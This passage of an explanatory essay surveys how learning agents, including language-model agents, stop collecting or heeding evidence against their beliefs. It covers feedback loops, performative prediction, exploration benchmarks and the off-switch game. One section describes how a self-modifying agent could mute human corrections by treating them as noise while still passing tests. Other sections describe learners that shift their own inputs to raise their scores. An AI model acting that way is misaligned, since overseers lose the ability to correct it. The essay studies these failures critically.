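The reply is right about the agent's reasoning, but it takes the agent's prior and discount factor for granted. The learner with a discount factor of 0.9 accepts from the start a 9 percent chance that the option is good and that it will abandon it. This is half of the 18 percent in the table because the learner's prior probability that the option is good is 0.5. Its designers may have reason to think that the probability is 0.8. With that prior, the same learner would quit only when failures outnumbered successes by four, and would abandon a good option 3.4 percent of the time instead of 18 percent. The designers may also care about a longer future than the agent does. In both cases, they would call its decision to stop a mistake, even though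 it followed correctly from the prior and discount factor they gave it.

People who start from different priors often come to agree as evidence accumulates, but only about questions the evidence bears on. Suppose the designers of the two-button agent give the feared environment a probability of one in a million, while the agent gives it 91 percent. After a million presses of the left button, neither probability has changed, although the designers and the agent have seen the same data and updated correctly.

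The word "optimal" also gives the designers little assurance. Earlier work had proved AIXI *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that in the class of all computable environments every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that always presses the left button. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory, whose recommendations depend on the choice of reference computer.

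Pressing the right button once would settle the disagreement, because any reward above zero would rule out the environment the agent fears. The designers believe this test would sacrifice almost no reward, but the agent will not run it because it believes the press carries a 91 percent risk of never earning any reward again.

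## How an agent's actions can remove the evidence against its model

The agent that always presses the left button could learn the truth by pressing the right one. Some agents make the truth harder to find, because their actions can determine which facts anyone records, change the facts themselves, or weaken their own responses to facts that contradict their models. Enforcing then changes what there is to observe, so it is more than a lack of exploration.

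### Crime records that follow the patrols

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to recommend where police should patrol. Officers discover crime only where they go, so the recommendations shape the records the software later learns from. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop with an urn of coloured balls.

An urn holds red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Every day, one officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The share of red balls is both the model's estimate of how much of the crime happens in A and the probability that the officer goes there. The officer discovers crime at the true rate in whichever area they visit, so the records contain no false entries.

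If crime is equally common in both areas, the share of red balls settles at a random value instead of one half. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely. With ten of each, the final share has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. More data don't bring the share back to one half, because an area that gets 70 percent of the patrols also produces about 70 percent of the recorded crimes.

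Patrols concentrate completely in one area if the rates differ at all, but not if they are equal. Suppose a patrol discovers a crime with probability 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B. The odds that the next recorded crime comes from B are then always 1.1 times the current odds that a patrol is sent there, so the records keep shifting patrols towards B. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols, although allocating them in proportion to crime would send 48 percent to A.

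This process can take a very long time. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, B's share typically reaches two thirds only after about 300,000 recorded crimes. Larger differences speed this up, and so does forgetting old records, because each new crime then carries more weight. In a simulation of two neighbourhoods in Oakland, California, each ball had a 1 percent chance of disappearing each day. Over 1,000 days, the model came to assign practically all patrols to the neighbourhood with 56.7 percent of the crime.

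This officer, unlike the greedy learner, keeps visiting both areas for a long time and could work out the true rates by dividing crimes by patrols. The urn only counts crimes, so it confuses the amount of crime with the amount of looking. Ensign and colleagues correct this by having the officer draw a second ball after each discovery and record the crime only if the two colours differ. With a share x of the patrols going to A and crime rates λ_A and λ_B, the chances of adding a ball become

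red: x·λ_A·(1 − x)  black: (1 − x)·λ_B·x

The numbers of crimes the filter keeps from A and B are in the ratio λ_A to λ_B, whatever x is. For example, if λ_A and λ_B are both 10 percent and A gets 900 of 1,000 patrols, officers discover about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B, and the filter keeps about 9 from each.

The same filter can screen the data fed into existing software. Ensign and colleagues tried it in simulations of PredPol, a program then in use in Los Angeles and other cities. The predictions fluctuated wildly between runs and missed the correct ratio until the filter was added, after which they fluctuated around that ratio, though still with a lot of noise.

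Residents' crime reports also weaken the loop because they enter the records without a patrol. If reports and discoveries get equal weight, then under the formula for the Oakland pair, the busier neighbourhood gets about 60 percent of the patrols in the long run, much closer to its 56.7 percent share of the crime. But both this result and the correction assume that reports and discoveries track the true rates, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting is skewed by area and type of crime. The correction also needs some patrols in both areas, because reweighting can't supply the records missing from one area if the police always go to the other.

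### Predictions that change the outcome

The urn assumes that patrols don't affect crime, but acting on a prediction can change the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions that influence their own outcomes *performative*. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) distinguishes self-fulfilling predictions from those that make themselves inaccurate. A self-fulfilling prediction, like the bank's, produces evidence in its own favour.

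Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of the data that results from using the model. The *performative risk* of θ is its average loss on D(θ). A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower average loss on the data it produces. A stable model may not be optimal, because another model might produce different data and have a lower average loss on those.

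Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which can stand for a bank with two types of customer, risky (x = 1) and safe (x = −1). The bank predicts a default probability of ½ + θ·x, while the true probability is

½ + μ·x + ε·θ·x

μ is the difference that would exist between the types without the bank's influence, and ε is the strength of that influence. Both are 0.2 in this example.

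| Model in use | Predicted default rate, risky type | Actual rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (θ = 0) | 50% | 70% | 0.250 |
| First trained model (θ = 0.2) | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable model (θ = 0.25) | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal model (θ = 0.333) | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

Each time the bank retrains on its latest data, it sets the new θ to μ + ε·θ. Repeated retraining converges to the stable value μ/(1 − ε), where the prediction is exactly right and retraining changes nothing. Yet 5 of the 75 percentage points come from the bank's own interest rates. The bank can't tell this from its current data, which would fit equally well if μ were 0.25 and the bank had no influence at all. As with the loose duct, the error is invisible because the data determine only a sum. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor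 as one whose optimality "cannot be refuted on the basis of the data that it induces".

The bank could detect its prediction's influence on defaults from older records. When the prediction rose from 50 to 70 percent, defaults rose from 70 to 74 percent, which gives ε = 0.2. But a bank that mistakes the rise in defaults for an ordinary change in its customers will retrain on new data and discard the comparison. Perdomo and colleagues note that retraining is the routine response to such shifts.

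The optimal model, at μ/(1 − 2ε), exaggerates the risk. It has the lowest error because it pushes defaults closer to certainty, which makes them easier to predict. It is optimal only in its prediction score, and the risky customers are worse off under it than under the stable model.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss function is well behaved and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. Otherwise it may never settle. For example, if the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least ½ and 1 whenever it predicts less, the retrained model's predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. They also prove a limit on the distance between stable and optimal models, which suggests that a stable model should be nearly as good as the best one.

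*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that this limit can be too loose to help, and that retraining can converge to the worst model available. In one version of its example, a shop chooses a level of advertising θ between 0 and 1. Advertising produces public interest z = 0.8·θ, and the shop's profit is θ·z − θ²/2. When the shop retrains, it treats the latest interest as fixed, so it sets θ equal to z. Starting from θ = 1, its advertising falls to 0.8, then 0.64, and eventually to zero, while its profit falls from 0.30 to 0.19, then 0.12, and eventually to zero. Each cut is the best response to the latest data. At the end, the shop doesn't advertise because it sees no interest, and the lack of advertising keeps interest at zero.

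Miller and colleagues conclude that the learner has to anticipate its own effect on the data. In their method, the learner first estimates how its model changes the data, then optimises as if that estimate were true. This is certainty equivalence again. The estimate requires data collected under several models, so the shop would have to vary its advertising to learn that advertising works.

### Learners that gain by shifting their own inputs

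The bank and the shop ignore their influence, but a learner can also exploit its influence to improve its score. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies how a learner's behaviour changes its own inputs. Such changes can be welcome, as when a collision warning prevents the crash it predicted. But a news recommender built to predict clicks can succeed either by modelling its readers better or by making them more predictable.

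In one test, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. The designers want a learner that considers only the current reward, so it should always defect. Learners trained with ordinary algorithms did, but they often cooperated under population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that tended to cooperate benefited from their own earlier moves, so they scored better and spread through the population, even though the reward rule stayed the same.

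Q-learning, a simpler algorithm, failed the test without any such selection. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. Because its current move usually matched its previous one, it credited the current cooperation with rewards that the earlier cooperation had produced.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader remained. The recommender's accuracy was then weak evidence of how well it modeled the readers who had left, because it no longer received clicks from them that could test its model.

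The simulation had these effects on readers built in, so it doesn't show how large they are on real platforms. It does show that changing the training method can amplify them without changing the objective. Among learners with less than 60 percent accuracy, however, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender. Commercial motives can add to the problem. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that firms with enough influence can use predictive models to steer people towards more profitable outcomes.

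### When correction counts as noise

Contrary evidence could still correct all of these learners if it reached them. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that an agent able to modify itself might lose even the ability to be corrected by such evidence. They call an agent *teachable* if, after any modifications it is allowed to make, new information from people can still change its beliefs and decisions in a general way.

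The argument starts with an agent that edits itself to increase its expected utility. Human correction sometimes reduces that utility as the agent currently measures it, so an edit that makes the agent less responsive to correction can look like an improvement. The agent might give feedback less weight, lose the concepts it needs to understand the feedback, or adopt a rule that rejects edits that would restore its responsiveness. It could keep performing well and passing tests throughout, because the tests examine its present behaviour, not how it would respond to a future correction.

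Under the thermostat's updating formula, an agent could give feedback less weight by assuming that corrections are noisier. If its uncertainty about a quantity is P and it assumes that corrections have noise variance σ², one correction closes P/(P + σ²) of the gap between its estimate and the corrected value. When P and σ² are both 1, one correction closes half the gap and five close 83 percent. If the agent changes its assumed σ² to 99, the first correction closes 1 percent and five close less than 5 percent. The agent still runs its update rule every time, which is why Wang and colleagues reject the objection that continual updates already keep an agent correctable.

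So far this is mainly an argument. The only experiment in the paper compares a classifier whose training stops at a fixed budget with one that trains for longer. Their accuracy was nearly the same, at 0.917 and 0.915. The same batch of corrections then improved held-out accuracy by 0.0050 in the first classifier and 0.0044 in the second, a difference much smaller than the reported spread of 0.003 to 0.004. Wang and colleagues call the study a toy. Neither classifier edited its own learning rule, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent would choose to become less teachable. They also cite research showing that neural networks can lose their ability to learn during long training, but those networks didn't choose this either.

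The argument's weakest assumption is that an agent benefits from muting correction. Accurate corrections about the world usually help an agent achieve its goals, so ignoring them usually works against those goals. The argument is more convincing for corrections that would change the goals themselves, because the agent's current goals may give it a reason to resist.

### An agent's own actions are not evidence

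An agent can also become wrongly confident by treating its own choices as information. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2010) gives the example of a statistician who observes one data point and uses a model to generate the next. The generated point comes from the statistician's own model, so it shouldn't change the statistician's beliefs. If the source then responds to that point, the response is evidence.

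Suppose an agent prescribes drugs for a patient who has one of two equally likely illnesses. A specialist who knew the illness would prescribe the matching drug 90 percent of the time. The agent picks illness 1 at random and prescribes drug 1. If it then treats its own prescription as evidence, as it would a specialist's, Bayes' rule raises the probability of illness 1 from 50 to 90 percent. A second identical prescription raises it to almost 99 percent, although nobody has examined the patient.

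Ortega and Braun avoid this by treating actions as *interventions*, which are values that the agent itself has set and which therefore carry no information about their usual causes. The weight of each hypothesis m becomes

weight of m ∝ P(m) × product of P(observation | m, history, action)

The update leaves out the probability of the agent's own action under m. In the example, the probability of illness 1 stays at 50 percent until the patient responds to the drug. Under their *Bayesian control rule*, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to these weights, acts as if it were true, and updates only on what the environment returns. The correction to the urn similarly removes the effect of the officer's own choices from the crime records.

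Models that learn by imitation can easily make this mistake. A specialist's prescription is evidence about the patient, because the specialist may have seen symptoms that the record leaves out. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) explains that a sequence model, such as a language model, that acts by predicting the next action can mistake its own actions for evidence about the task if some hidden factor influenced the actions it learned from. The problem doesn't arise without such hidden factors, and many applications may hardly suffer from it.

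Even an agent that updates its beliefs correctly can't learn from evidence its policy never collects, so Ortega and Braun's proof that the control rule finds the right policy needs a further condition. If a false hypothesis makes the same predictions as the true one while the agent follows the right policy, it must also recommend that policy in the long run, so that failing to rule it out does no lasting harm.

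### Beliefs that survive because nobody acts against them

Economists describe this outcome in general terms as a *self-confirming equilibrium*, a concept Levine and Fudenberg (1993) defined for games in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. Each player does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens but may be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently. In the more familiar Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' actual strategies. The 1993 paper included theorems giving conditions under which self-confirming play leads to the same outcome as a Nash equilibrium, but Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, disproved one of them with a counterexample.

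*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) gives an example in which an agency sets policy for two countries that want foreign investment. A unit of investment is worth 3 in total if the country grants the investor a monopoly and 4 if it insists on competition. Both countries normally grant monopolies. Occasionally one refuses, and the investor puts everything into the other. The agency's records correctly show that a country without monopolies gets no investment. If both refused, the investor would still invest and the total value would be higher, but the two never refuse at the same time. Even if each refused independently 10 percent of the time, the missing evidence would appear in only 1 percent of periods.

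A mistake that leads to action is easier to discover. In another of their examples, a ruler takes one of the four units a peasant harvests in peacetime and all four in wartime, and war is as likely as peace. The peasant expects to keep 1.5 units on average by planting, against 1 from eating the seed, and so plants. An adviser notices that high taxes raise more revenue and recommends making them permanent. The peasant then stops planting, revenue falls to zero, and the ruler finds out that the advice was wrong. Fudenberg and Levine find that such mistakes can still harm patient decision-makers more than mistaken inaction does, because they experiment enough to overcome many false beliefs that would otherwise hold them back.

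*Learning action-oriented models through active inference* (Tschantz, Seth and Buckley, 2020) describes a similar outcome in a single learner and calls it a *bad bootstrap*. Active inference is a theory in which perception, learning and action all reduce the mismatch between an agent's model and its observations. The agent can revise its beliefs or act to make its observations match them. Since the model also contains the agent's goals, the second option amounts to enforcing the model.

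In one study, a simulated bacterium senses whether it is facing a food source and can either run forward or tumble into a random new direction. After 4,000 learning steps, 36 percent of the agents that pursued only their goal could not approach the source at all, and the result was the same after 10,000 steps. Every agent that also valued information, or that acted at random while learning, could approach it. One of the failed agents had learned a model that wrongly predicted tumbling was better than running for keeping it facing the source. It therefore tumbled constantly and never collected the evidence that running works.

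Like the agent with the loose duct, the purely goal-directed agents predicted the results of their own actions well, and better than any of the other agents, although their models were the least accurate overall. Agents that balanced pursuing their goal against gathering information also had less accurate models than those that acted at random, but they learned to reach the source in fewer steps.

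Tschantz and colleagues also helped an agent correct a bad model by adding expected information gain to its reasons for acting. The agent tumbled for about 900 steps, until it expected to learn little more from tumbling, and then tried running and discovered its mistake. This remedy depends on the agent expecting to learn something. For the agent that receives corrections, the expected information gain from one correction is ½·ln(1 + P/σ²), which is 0.35 nats if it assumes a noise variance of 1 but only 0.005 if it assumes 99. An agent that has come to treat corrections as noise would therefore expect to learn almost nothing from asking for one.

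## How well present AI agents explore and revise their beliefs

A language-model agent can learn in four ways, and one can stop while another continues. Training sets the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its responses, and developers usually leave these fixed after release. Within a task, the agent can still revise its beliefs because its input includes what it has done and seen so far, but this learning disappears when the task ends. Some agents also store notes for later sessions. Finally, developers can train a released model further on data from its use, which changes the weights again.

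Stored notes can lock in a mistake that would otherwise have been temporary. If an agent notes that an upload tool is broken, it will avoid the tool in later sessions and won't discover that someone has repaired it. Sharing notes between copies of an agent can make this worse. For example, the greedy learner abandons the better of two options 43 percent of the time. If ten copies learn separately, the chance that all ten abandon the better option is about 0.02 percent. If they pool their readings and act as one learner, the chance is 43 percent. If they share only their conclusions, so that all ten stop as soon as one gives up, it is 99.6 percent.

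### Bandit problems in words

In *Can large language models explore in-context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave language models slot-machine problems described in words. The models' weights stayed fixed, so they could learn only from the history of choices and payoffs in the prompt. The only setup that explored satisfactorily was GPT-4 reasoning step by step, with a summary of past results that the researchers had computed for it.

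To study why such agents fail, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, had three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model each press buttons with unknown payoffs 50 times. With ten buttons and step-by-step reasoning, the two larger models tried 65 percent of the buttons on average and the smallest tried 40 percent. Without the reasoning, all three tried only 25 percent. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried just 45 percent. The models mostly stopped trying new buttons after about ten presses and settled on the best of those they had tried, much like the greedy learner.

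The smallest model also tended to simply copy its history. When the researchers filled that history with repetitions of one button, the model chose that button 96 percent of the time, regardless of the reward. The largest model did so only 14 percent of the time.

Models can act greedily even when they know the right method. Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model to apply UCB, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to each option's average payoff, with a larger bonus for options the agent has tried less often. In 87 percent of cases, the model correctly worked out which button UCB would choose. It then pressed that button in only 21 percent of those cases, and in 58 percent it pressed the button that looked best among those it had already tried. When the setup made the agent try every button once at the start, the largest model almost matched UCB, so it could use evidence well but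 did not collect enough on its own.

With only 50 presses for 20 buttons, though, the larger models lost less than UCB did, because UCB was still giving up reward to explore when the game ended. Low coverage is a mistake only if the agent has enough time left to benefit from exploring.

These are also small, old models, and size helps. In preliminary tests for *Semantic Bandits* (2026), two models with 8 billion parameters explored too little to be useful for the study, while Qwen3-14B performed about as well as the 32-billion-parameter version.

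### Exploring too little and re-testing too much

In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested models up to GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, on searches with a fixed number of queries. In one task, the agent explores a tree whose branches hide rewards. Some branches start well but barely improve, while others start badly and lead to the highest rewards. With 48 queries, GPT-5 found 63 percent of the maximum reward on average. A rule a few lines long, which picks the next node at random but favours nodes below well-rewarded ones, found 96 percent.

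Splitting the budget shows that the agent's early commitments caused much of this loss. When four separate runs of GPT-5 got 12 queries each, the best of the four results averaged 94 percent. A single run could have asked the same 48 questions, so splitting can help only an agent that searches suboptimally. An agent that commits early benefits because each run commits to a different branch. For example, if a full-length run succeeds 30 percent of the time and a quarter-length run 20 percent, four quarter-length runs succeed at least once 59 percent of the time. The gain was less reliable in another task, where GPT-5 did slightly worse with three or four runs than with one.

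An agent can also waste measurements by testing the same thing repeatedly. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, simulated a laboratory in which an agent has 60 noisy measurements to find a good protein variant. The agent can measure a new candidate or re-test an old one, and at the end it nominates a winner. The table gives results on an artificial landscape, where the starting candidate had a value of 6.87, and on scrambled data from the real protein GB1. The best candidate in each has a value of 8.76.

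| Agent | Re-tests, artificial | Winner's value | Re-tests, GB1 | Winner's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple guessing rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

On GB1, Gemini 2.5 Flash measured only about four different candidates in a whole campaign, and DeepSeek V3.1 measured between two and three. Both models and Opus 4.7 kept re-testing the same candidates heavily even when Karim and Keon removed the noise, which meant that repeating a measurement could add no information.

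The models re-tested candidates mainly because they lacked new ones to try, though this could look like excessive caution. Most variants don't work, and the laboratory rejected most of the new names the models proposed. Giving the models a list of untried candidates reduced re-testing in all three, and on GB1 it closed most of the gap between the two weakest models and the guessing rule. Giving them a running summary of their readings changed the share of re-tests by at most five percentage points.

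Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem. On the artificial landscape, it searched about as well as the guessing rule but often nominated a candidate it had measured only once, so the reading may have been lucky. GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest of the five, did best on GB1, although its lead over the guessing rule there is uncertain.

Poor exploration causes more failures on some tasks than on others. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) attributes about 78 percent of an agent's failures on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, to choosing the wrong search direction, but about 6 percent of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants. In *RoboQuest* (2026), where models control robots that have to search and inspect objects, missing evidence was the largest cause of failure for each of three models, at 43 to 46 percent, compared with 18 to 21 percent for clumsy execution.

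### Testing a guess that seems right

An agent may explore well while it has no theory and then stop testing once it has one. The psychologist Peter Wason isolated this habit in a classic experiment. Participants learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and propose other triples to find out what it is. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up" may try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and be told each time that the triple fits. The rule is actually any three increasing numbers, and the participant can discover that their guess is too narrow only by trying a triple that breaks it, such as 1, 2, 3.

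Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave eleven language models up to 45 turns on games of this kind. In about 40 percent of its tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed a triple that violated its current guess, and it found the rule in 73 percent of games. Most models ran fewer such tests and succeeded less often. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, its success rate rose from 33 to 41 percent, but the share of its tests that violated its guess fell from about a third to an eighth.

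Testing an example that fits the guess is not always a sign of bias, because the result can still refute the guess if the true rule is narrower. But most of the hidden rules in this study were broad, so examples that did not fit the guess were more useful tests. Instructions to consider opposites or to track two rules at once raised the reasoning models' average success rate from 42 to 56 percent.

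An agent's mistaken belief can affect how it searches for evidence or how it uses what it finds. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) separates these effects by planting a wrong answer before agents search for the right one. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 percentage points, mainly because its searches turned up the relevant evidence 41 points less often. GLM-5's accuracy fell by 21 points, even though it found and opened that evidence about as often as it did without the planted answer. The experiment detected no effect on Claude Opus 5.

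Agents can also overlook evidence when they have no wrong answer to defend. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) placed the solution to a task in the agent's environment. Agents often found it but continued with their original plan. On SWE-Bench, a test of software repair, two models sometimes saw the solution and did not use it, and in more than 96 percent of those cases their reasoning never mentioned it. More probing would not have helped them, because they had already seen the evidence.

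### How training reduces variety

The tests above leave the weights fixed. Models can also stop exploring during training, when their own choices determine what data they learn from. Developers train models to reason by having them write several solutions to a problem, checking the answers automatically, and raising the probability of the *tokens* (words or parts of words) in solutions that score above average. A solution's *advantage* is its score minus the average.

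*Policy entropy* measures how much variety remains in the model's choices:

H = −(sum of p·ln p)

where p runs over the probabilities of the possible next tokens. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a split of 99 to 1 gives 0.056. *Entropy collapse* is a steep fall in this quantity during training.

A model with two solution methods shows why this can preserve a mistake. Method A works 60 percent of the time and method B works 80 percent. If p is the probability of choosing B, the average push towards B in standard training is proportional to

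p·(1 − p)·(0.8 − 0.6)

At p = 0.5 this is 0.05, and at p = 0.01 it is about 0.002. The push still favours the better method but is 25 times weaker. With eight solutions per problem, 92 percent of batches would contain no attempt at B and so provide no evidence about it.

Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that a simple curve fits the relation between entropy and accuracy R on held-out problems:

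R = −a·e^H + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. As entropy (H) falls, accuracy rises towards a ceiling of b − a, which it reaches at H = 0. For example, with a = 0.15 and b = 0.75, accuracy is about 48 percent at an entropy of 0.6, 58 percent at 0.1 and 60 percent at zero. Once entropy is down to 0.1, the model can gain little more accuracy by becoming more certain. The curve describes training without measures to preserve entropy, so it doesn't rule out a higher ceiling under other methods.

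According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cui and colleagues attribute the fall in entropy to the covariance between the policy and the advantage. If tokens that are already likely also tend to have high advantages, training makes them even more likely and entropy falls. Reinforcing a rare token with a high advantage can raise entropy.

Later work has narrowed down the cause of entropy collapse. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies tokens with positive advantages as the main drivers and proposes changing their weight in training. It also finds that models whose entropy collapses more severely are worse calibrated, so their confidence is a poorer guide to whether they are right. *UloRL* (2025) attributes the collapse to further training on tokens the model has already mastered. In its experiments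 on three models, leaving those tokens out made entropy rise during training instead of falling.

Simpler measures have worked less well. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that sampling more randomly delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it, and reports that some methods that give extra weight to uncertain tokens are unreliable. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) attributes part of the collapse to training problems that progress poorly in difficulty, so it also adjusts their order. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) proposes reinforcing uncertain choices more strongly when they succeed and penalizing confident ones more strongly when they fail.

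Falling entropy is harmless if the model has settled on the best method, and reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce exploration. When Schmied and colleagues trained the smallest Gemma model on payoffs from bandit games, the share of buttons it tried fell at first but ended 12 percent higher after 30,000 updates. Trying new buttons earns more within the same game, so the reward encourages exploration. Rewarding correct answers to separate mathematics problems gives the model no comparable reason to keep alternative methods.

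### When a network can no longer learn

A network can become worse at learning even while it keeps receiving informative data, a problem called *loss of plasticity*. It resembles the thermostat that has stopped updating, rather than the one that never turns on its heater. Dohare and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which required telling two kinds of image apart. In one setup, accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about as accurate as a network without hidden layers. Each task supplied fresh, correctly labelled examples, so missing evidence cannot explain the decline.

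Over long training, many of a network's internal units can become inactive or redundant, which leaves fewer able to respond to new data. Dohare and colleagues preserved the ability to learn by continually resetting a small share of the least useful units.

Loss of plasticity matters little for a model whose weights stay fixed after release. It becomes a risk if developers keep training the model for months or years on data from its use. Because those data depend on what the model does, the model could stop collecting evidence against a mistake and also lose the ability to learn from that evidence. Developers would have more trouble locating such a mistake in the weights than in a written memory, where they can read a note and delete it.

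### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

The strongest recent agents explore far better than most of the models in these experiments. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 game-like environments without instructions, in which an agent has to find out what its actions do and how to win. The score compares how many actions the agent takes with how many people take when playing for the first time. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best model scored 0.51 percent. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) attributed the gap between models and humans partly to limited exploration and hypothesis revision. By late November, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, listed GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 98 percent.

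The setup around the model strongly affects these results. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while an adapted setup also preserves its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup and 99.9 percent with the adapted one. Zvi Mowshowitz reported that, of the newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent with the standard setup (*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026) and Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent (*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026).

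Poor memory caused some of what looked like poor exploration. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in July under the official setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarizing older context tripled the model's score. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

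A routine that makes the agent test its theory can help even more. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. With this routine and the same weights, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13 to 95 percent. The higher score includes a second attempt at games where the first went badly.

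Liew (2026) objects in *Explore Before You Solve* that trivial strategies, such as repeating a single action, work in all 25 public games, so success there doesn't require intelligent exploration. But random play scored zero in Liew's comparison, so such strategies are unlikely to explain a score of 95 percent. The objection also doesn't apply to GPT-6 Astra's results, which come from games outside the public set.

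Models still differ in how well they explore. Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scored 82 percent on ARC-AGI-2, the earlier benchmark of puzzles that require no interaction, but under 3 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

### Winning with a wrong theory

An agent can also win a game without understanding it, and then it has little reason to look further. In May 2026, ARC Prize examined 160 replays of two earlier models for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The belief was false, but the level was forgiving enough to win anyway. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus 4.7 decided that it should click each target to fill it, and it never recovered. GPT-5.5 more often made the opposite mistake. It considered a wider range of ideas, including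 correct ones, but failed to settle on one and act on it.

To score near 100 percent, an agent has to recover from mistakes like Opus 4.7's when a later level exposes them. But because the score counts actions, further tests of a theory that already works lower it. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels, which suggests that it explores efficiently but doesn't show how long it would keep checking a successful theory. If an agent's job repeated the first level every day, the agent could keep winning with the teleportation theory and never observe anything that contradicted it.

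## Learning what people want, and when the agent stops asking

So far, the agents' models have mostly been about how the world responds to their actions. An assistant also needs a model of what people want, which is harder to check. A thermostat can measure the temperature, but software that books someone's train can't measure how well the choice suits the traveller. It has to infer this from what the traveller chooses, says and refuses. An assistant can therefore probe by asking a question or giving the person a chance to object. *Deference* means letting a person decide or correct the agent, rather than having the agent act on its own estimate. An agent that stops deferring may also lose its main source of evidence about what people want.

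### What a question is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, so their interests don't conflict.

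A robot that decides alone acts if U is positive on average, and so expects max(E[U], 0). If it waits for a person who never errs, the action goes ahead only when it does good, which is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The difference is the gain from deferring:

gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

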